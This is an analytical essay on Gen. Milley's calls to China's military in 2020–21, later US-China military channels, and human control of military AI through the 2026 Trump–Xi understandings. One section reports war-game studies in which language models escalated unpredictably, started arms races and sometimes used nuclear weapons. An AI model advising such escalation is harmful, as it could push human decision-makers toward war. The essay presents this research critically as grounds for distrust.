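Milley explained the calls to the Senate on September 28, 2021. Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* quotes him as saying that "concerning intelligence" had led American officials to believe China was worried about an attack. He was certain that Trump did not intend one, so the danger came from China's mistaken fear.

A government that expects an attack puts its forces on alert. Its rival cannot tell whether the alert is defensive and raises its own readiness, which seems to confirm the original fear. If the first government becomes convinced that war is coming, it may decide to fire its missiles before it loses them. Crisis stability can break down in this way even though neither government wants to fight. By telling Li the truth, Milley was protecting American forces as well as Chinese ones.

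A government planning a surprise attack would also deny it, so Li needed some reason to believe Milley. Their acquaintance helped a little. Milley also gave him an argument about how great powers go to war, which he described to the House Armed Services Committee the day after his Senate testimony. According to Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials*, he had told Li that tensions would build first and senior officials of all kinds would be calling back and forth. The PLA could check for those signs itself, which made the argument more useful than a bare assurance.

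Chinese accounts suggest that Milley's message addressed only part of China's fear. A military source told the South China Morning Post, in *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*, that the PLA thought Washington was trying to goad it into retaliating. A promise not to attack does little to address that fear, because the PLA expected a provocation that would make China shoot first. In November, an American rear admiral, Michael Studeman, visited Taiwan unannounced. Taiwanese media then reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Kelly Craft, the ambassador to the United Nations, also planned to visit.

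The source said the PLA wanted to know whether Studeman's trip meant that some people in the Pentagon supported a plot by Trump. The PLA complained to the American attachés in Beijing, and Li's subordinates sent a messenger to the US consulate in Hong Kong. Several weeks of such contacts led to the January call, after which neither Craft nor Pompeo visited Taiwan. This is one anonymous account, published after Milley's testimony, and it doesn't establish that the call stopped the visits. But it agrees with the memorandum that the PLA sought contact before the second call.

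The PLA had visible reasons for concern. A think tank founded by retired Chinese officers counted at least 17 flights by American strategic bombers near China's southern coast in 2020, about a third more than in previous years. Zhou Chenming, a researcher in Beijing, told the newspaper that the PLA could only raise its readiness in response.

A second anonymous source said that Beijing ordered its troops in the South China Sea not to fire the first shot, soon after Esper spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in August. If true, this is better evidence for the value of talking than anything known about Milley's calls, because the conversation was followed by an order to the troops most likely to start a war by accident.

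### What Milley promised, and on whose authority

The dispute centers on a line in *Peril*, which reports that Milley told Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Trump said that Milley should be tried for treason if this was true, and that he himself had never considered attacking China. Senator Marco Rubio urged President Joe Biden to fire Milley, but Biden said he had "great confidence" in him.

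Milley's version in the House used similar words but had a different meaning. After explaining that tensions would build before any war, he recalled saying, "Hell; Gen. Li, I'll probably give you a call", and then that the United States was not going to attack. He told the committee that he would never tip off an enemy about an actual plan. Representative Vicky Hartzler still thought he should resign. Representative Michael Turner demanded a transcript and complained that nobody in Congress had known that a nuclear power feared an American attack. Milley replied that the intelligence had gone into the president's daily briefing and offered to go through it with Turner line by line. The Pentagon did not commit to releasing a transcript.

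Without a transcript, the public cannot tell which version is right. In the book's version, Milley made a promise he had no right to make. If Trump had later ordered a surprise attack, Milley would have had to break his word or betray the operation. In his own version, he was pointing out that Li would see a war coming. That point is defensible, but he put it carelessly to a general who was listening for hidden meanings.

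The evidence that Milley had authority to make the calls is much stronger. The president and the defense secretary can give a Chairman duties beyond advising them, and standing Pentagon guidance called for routine contact with the PLA to keep incidents from escalating. Milley made the October call at Defense Secretary Esper's direction, which a Chinese statement partly supports. On October 29, a PLA spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China the United States had no plans to start a crisis. Milley repeated that message to Li the next day.

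Milley's authority for the January call was less direct. In mid-December Miller had approved the general framework for military talks with China, which gave priority to the Chairman's calls. The Pentagon's China office reviewed Milley's talking points, and its head spoke to a Chinese major general two days before the call. Milley testified that Miller, Pompeo and Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, knew of the calls.

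Miller told Fox News in September 2021 that he had not authorized such a call, and that Milley should resign if the book was accurate. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Milley told the Senate only that he had coordinated with Miller's staff, and officials can approve a call under an existing policy without a personal order from the secretary. Drew Thompson, who once managed the Pentagon's relations with China, read the memorandum and concluded that Milley had followed protocol and was "fully within his authority".

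Milley said he was conveying the president's intent, but his memorandum does not list Trump among the people he informed. Trump later denied ever thinking of attacking China, which suggests that Milley described his intent correctly, but this doesn't resolve Trump's complaint that Milley had dealt with the Chinese behind his back.

Other reports in *Peril* raise harder questions about civilian control than the calls do. According to Lemire and Burns, the book says that Milley recommended postponing military exercises in the Pacific and asked senior officers to swear that they would involve him if Trump ordered a nuclear launch. His spokesman said that Milley had reminded the officers of long-established procedures, but did not say whether he had insisted on being involved. If Milley did make his involvement a condition of a launch, he came close to taking command, though his role was to advise.

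A second memorandum concerned Milley's January 8 conversation with House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who was worried about Trump's state of mind. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) reports that Milley "immediately informed" Miller about it. Milley testified that he had told Pelosi the president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons but "doesn't launch them alone". He denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command.

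The dispute continued after Milley retired. Biden preemptively pardoned him on January 20, 2025, Biden's last day as president. Later that month Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered an investigation. In May the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked the Pentagon's inspector general for a new inquiry into whether Milley had undermined civilian control. *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley’s conduct* (Shane, 2025) reported that earlier findings had not satisfied them. The pardon protects Milley from federal prosecution but does not stop the Pentagon from examining his conduct.

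### The channels since 2021

Biden's officials wanted more contact with the PLA but had trouble getting it. In 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, sought a conversation with Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Chinese defense ministry spokesman replied that the United States should not talk about a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific".

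After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military channels. Top-level talks resumed only in December 2023, after Milley had retired, when his successor, Charles Q. Brown, spoke by video with Liu Zhenli, who then held Li's former post. Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reports that the Americans stressed avoiding miscalculation and that the Chinese spokesman called the outcome "positive and constructive".

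Washington also wanted a channel between the commanders whose ships and aircraft encounter each other. Task & Purpose reported that these officers had still not talked after other contacts resumed. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, a later successor to Davidson in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video to Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. He used part of the call to urge the PLA to reconsider "dangerous, coercive and potentially escalatory tactics", according to The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk*.

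The two militaries held policy talks in Beijing the same month. In April 2025 they met in Shanghai under the maritime safety agreement. The PLA had boycotted a meeting under that agreement in December 2020. But Kurt Campbell, a senior official on Asia under Biden, wrote in October 2025 that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road", according to the magazine The Watch.

At the end of that month Hegseth met the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. They agreed to set up new channels "to de-conflict and de-escalate any issues that arise", according to Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025), which cites CNN. It is unclear how much the two militaries have used them since.

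It is also less clear whom an American officer should call. Senior PLA officers held far fewer meetings abroad in 2025 than in 2024, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study of Chinese military diplomacy. In January 2026, the defense ministry put Liu and General Zhang Youxia under investigation. Two weeks later Li's old post was vacant, and the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, thought it unclear who was managing the PLA day to day. China's legislature formally dismissed both men from the state's military commission on August 28, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

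Lieutenant General Zhu Chuansheng has since been acting chief of the Joint Staff Department. He is one rank below Li and has no seat on the Central Military Commission. NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reports that a new commission is not due until the fall of 2027. An American Chairman who wanted to repeat Milley's call would therefore reach an acting chief who is further from Xi than Li was. After the purges, such an officer would have good reason to stay close to his prepared remarks.

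### Whether channels work in a crisis

The best sign that Milley's calls worked is the last entry in his list, which cites reports on January 30, 2021, that the PLA was lowering its readiness. But Biden had taken office ten days earlier, and China's fear had been about Trump, so the change of president explains the lower readiness at least as well as a call three weeks before. The calls may still have helped. Tian Shichen, who directs a center on military law in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that they had improved control over front-line troops on both sides.

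China's response to sudden crises has been worse. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, suggests that Americans learned from the hotline with the Soviet Union to expect fast replies to urgent messages, and that Beijing does not share this expectation.

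China was using military contacts as a diplomatic signal before the dispute over Milley. Roll Call's *U.S. China Mil-to-Mil Ties Set to Reach Historic High* (2015) reported that Beijing switched them on and off as relations changed. Such contacts are most likely to stop when relations are worst, as they did in 2022. China may also see an advantage in leaving calls unanswered, because a reliable hotline would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near its coast, and Beijing would prefer them to stay away.

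The conditions in 2020 were unusually good for a call. The fear had grown over months, it was false, and both militaries wanted to talk. Milley's case for regular contact is strong in those conditions, and even an eight-day wait was tolerable. After a collision at sea, the two sides might have only hours, and they would be arguing about something that had really happened. A call that takes a week to arrange would be little help. Direct lines between regional commanders would work better in that kind of crisis, provided officers at both ends had standing orders to answer.

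## Human control of military AI and talks with China

Milley wanted AI to help American forces act faster than an enemy, but wanted people to decide when to use force. In the June 2023 NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, he said the nature of war rests on the assumption that humans drive the decisions. By that reasoning, a war run by machines would change the nature of war, which he otherwise treated as permanent.

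### What American policy requires

Milley told NPR that US policy was "to ensure that humans remain in the decision-making loop", and that this was "not the policy necessarily" of adversaries developing AI. A human "in the loop" usually means that a weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon's rules did not require a person to approve the target. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, five months before the interview.

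The directive permits autonomous weapons. Senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long may therefore exercise enough judgment by deciding to launch it, even if nobody approves each target. The 2023 text was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Department of War cited it.

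Milley's description fits nuclear weapons better than other weapons, for which he overstated the rule. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Milley's contrast with adversaries is also doubtful in China's case. A year later, he and Schmidt wrote that Beijing forbids AI from making choices in live situations, which would be stricter than the American rule. The evidence for so broad a ban is thin, but the PLA's newspaper does insist on human commanders, even as robots at the front gain freedom to fire. The two countries' stated positions look similar, since both reserve large decisions for people and allow machines a role in small ones.

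In the 2024 essay, Milley argued that the United States should make sure its military AI can tell military from civilian targets, keep it under human command, and test it continuously in real-world conditions. It should do this even if China refuses to cooperate, and should press allies and adversaries to adopt similar procedures. The essay proposed using economic measures to keep countries that refused from acquiring the technology.

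The restrictions would be hard to use against China. Washington already limits China's access to advanced chips for competitive reasons, and it tightened those limits in November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China faces these limits whether or not it accepts rules on its weapons, so they give it no reason to accept them. Restrictions might work better on smaller countries that buy their systems from America or its allies.

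Human command can also mean very little in practice. Milley and Schmidt described Lavender, an Israeli program that identified suspected militants in Gaza so that the air force could strike their homes. They cited a +972 Magazine report that people spent just 20 seconds authorizing each attack. Lavender technically had a human in the loop, but 20 seconds is hardly long enough to check who else is in a house. A rule that requires only a person's approval would allow this, so a useful rule would also have to cover how much time the person has, what information they see, and whether they can realistically refuse.

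### The false alarm of 1983

Milley and Schmidt warned that, in the worst case, AI warfare could endanger humanity, and they cited a Soviet false alarm as a historical example. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a missile-warning center near Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

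Petrov was useful because he knew things the system did not take into account, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. Milley and Schmidt worried that once AI handles such alerts, nobody may be able to catch its mistakes. Petrov's case supports their concern, but it also shows how much can depend on which person is on duty. He could not launch anything himself. His job was to advise his superiors, and an officer who trusted the computers more might have told them that an attack was coming. They would then have decided how to respond based on the computers' mistake.

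### Language models in war games

The essay also cited war games played by AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as evidence. Milley and Schmidt wrote that the models were more likely than human players to escalate suddenly to war, including nuclear war. They did not name a study, but the three companies match those in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in January 2024.

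Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had copies of the same language model run all of them. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, while a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual safety training and so would be a poor choice of adviser.

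This experiment had no human players, so it cannot support the comparison in the essay. Max Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, did compare models with people in *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had OpenAI's models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. Overall, though, the models and the experts agreed considerably, which is a milder finding than the one Milley and Schmidt reported.

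The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in, even when it was losing badly. Companies have since released several stronger models.

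These experiments cannot show how likely AI is to start a war. The researchers wrote the scenarios and included nuclear weapons among the options, and a model that destroys a fictional country may be treating the exercise as a game. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch weapons. The results are more relevant to AI as an adviser. An officer in a crisis might ask a model for options, and the experiments give reason to distrust a confident recommendation to escalate.

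### The Cold War precedent

Milley and Schmidt concluded that the United States and China had to talk. They noted that the Soviet Union and the United States had built "a strong regime of nuclear safety measures" during a more intense rivalry, and that Chinese officials also had incentives to cooperate. Neither country wants terrorists to obtain dangerous robots, and both may want to keep such weapons from other states. Milley and Schmidt thought that even if the talks produced only shared language about the use of AI in war, they could be the basis for something greater. Milley had drawn a similar comparison in his 2023 NPR interview, pointing out that earlier arms control had been a response to the power of certain weapons.

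Cold War treaties that limited the number of weapons are a weak precedent for an agreement on military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and from the late 1980s their inspectors could visit bases and factories. Nobody can count software this way. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look exactly like one that does not, and an update could remove that requirement overnight. To check, an inspector would have to examine the code running on the weapon, which neither military is likely to allow because the code would also reveal how to defeat the weapon.

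Other Cold War agreements did not depend on counting. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. A captain could see whether the other side was following those rules. Similar agreements could work for military AI. The United States and China could agree, for example, to keep unmanned vessels a certain distance from each other's crewed ships, or to warn each other when a system malfunctions. These measures are modest, but they concern behavior that both sides can observe.

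Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping the technology from terrorists, but it is partly too late, because the groups Milley and Schmidt had in mind already have simple drones. In the same essay, they described how Islamic State dropped small munitions from cheap drones in 2016 and how Houthi attacks in the Red Sea tripled the cost of shipping from Asia to Europe. The two governments could still try to deny such groups large coordinated swarms, though much of the necessary software and hardware is commercially available.

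Shared language was the least ambitious of the essay's proposals, and unofficial work on it had already begun. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. This matters because states interpret the central term, human control of autonomous weapons, in widely different ways, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI suggests that nuclear-armed states could instead identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilizing.

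### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks began in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit the previous November. They ended without a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, took this as a sign of growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that only human leaders should make such decisions.

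*AI, NC3 and the future of strategic stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the Lima statement covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the systems for nuclear command and communication. Those systems include the sensors that warn of an attack. The 1983 failure was in a warning system, so the same accident could happen today without either country breaking its word.

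Under Trump, talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel the two governments could use to alert each other to serious AI incidents. At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi approved the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. But it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

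The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a poor start for talks meant to produce shared language. According to the same list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but the list does not link that memorandum to AI.

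Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

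Those statements describe different agreements. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but one about "major" operations might cover only the start of a campaign. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack, watches a screen or wrote the orders a week before. A rule limited to major operations would change little for either military, since American policy already requires human judgment and the Chinese Communist Party does not want software commanding its army.

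China's published account does not confirm even that much. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this call to Xi alone and does not mention military AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had already urged human control at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs on the technology. Bessent may have described a private exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have applied a general remark to weapons. China has little reason to deny an understanding that matches its public position.

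*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. For now it is a political statement that only one side has described in detail. It extends beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima statement, but it is weaker in form because both leaders affirmed the same sentence in Lima. Milley and Schmidt had hoped that talks would at least begin with agreed wording.

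### Speed and the human decision

Milley valued AI largely for its speed. In the essay, Milley and Schmidt wrote that AI could simulate an operation thousands of times and drastically shorten the time between preparation and execution. They also expected algorithms to guide robots through cities by making "split-second decisions". People cannot approve decisions that quickly, so the speed he valued seems to conflict with his insistence on human control.

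The best way to reconcile the two is to divide the decisions. People would choose whether to fight, for what purpose, in which area and against what kinds of target. Machines would do the work that has to be fast, such as sorting sensor data, steering around obstacles and intercepting missiles. AI could also give people more time to think. Suppose a commander has 15 minutes to respond to a warning, and his staff needs ten to work out what is happening. If software did that in one minute, he would have 14 minutes to decide instead of five. This division is consistent with the Pentagon's directive and with Milley's demand for human command.

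Competition may take that extra time away. In Milley's account, the side that completes its decisions first has the advantage, so a commander who spends the minutes saved by software on thinking gives up part of that advantage. As the machines improve, the human step becomes the slowest part of the process, and each side has a reason to shorten it. Chinese scholars have called the result a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021), a research center in Washington. Both terms describe fighting too fast for people to control. The 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets suggest that human review can shrink almost to nothing before anyone formally abolishes it, even against an enemy with no comparable AI.

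Milley expected enemies to cut the links between small units and their headquarters, and they would try to cut the links to drones as well. Once a drone loses its link, a human can no longer approve each strike. The drone can return home, which makes it useless wherever the enemy can jam it, or it can attack within limits that a commander set before launch. The kind of war Milley expected will often require the second option. The human decision would then be setting those limits, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether that counts as being "involved".
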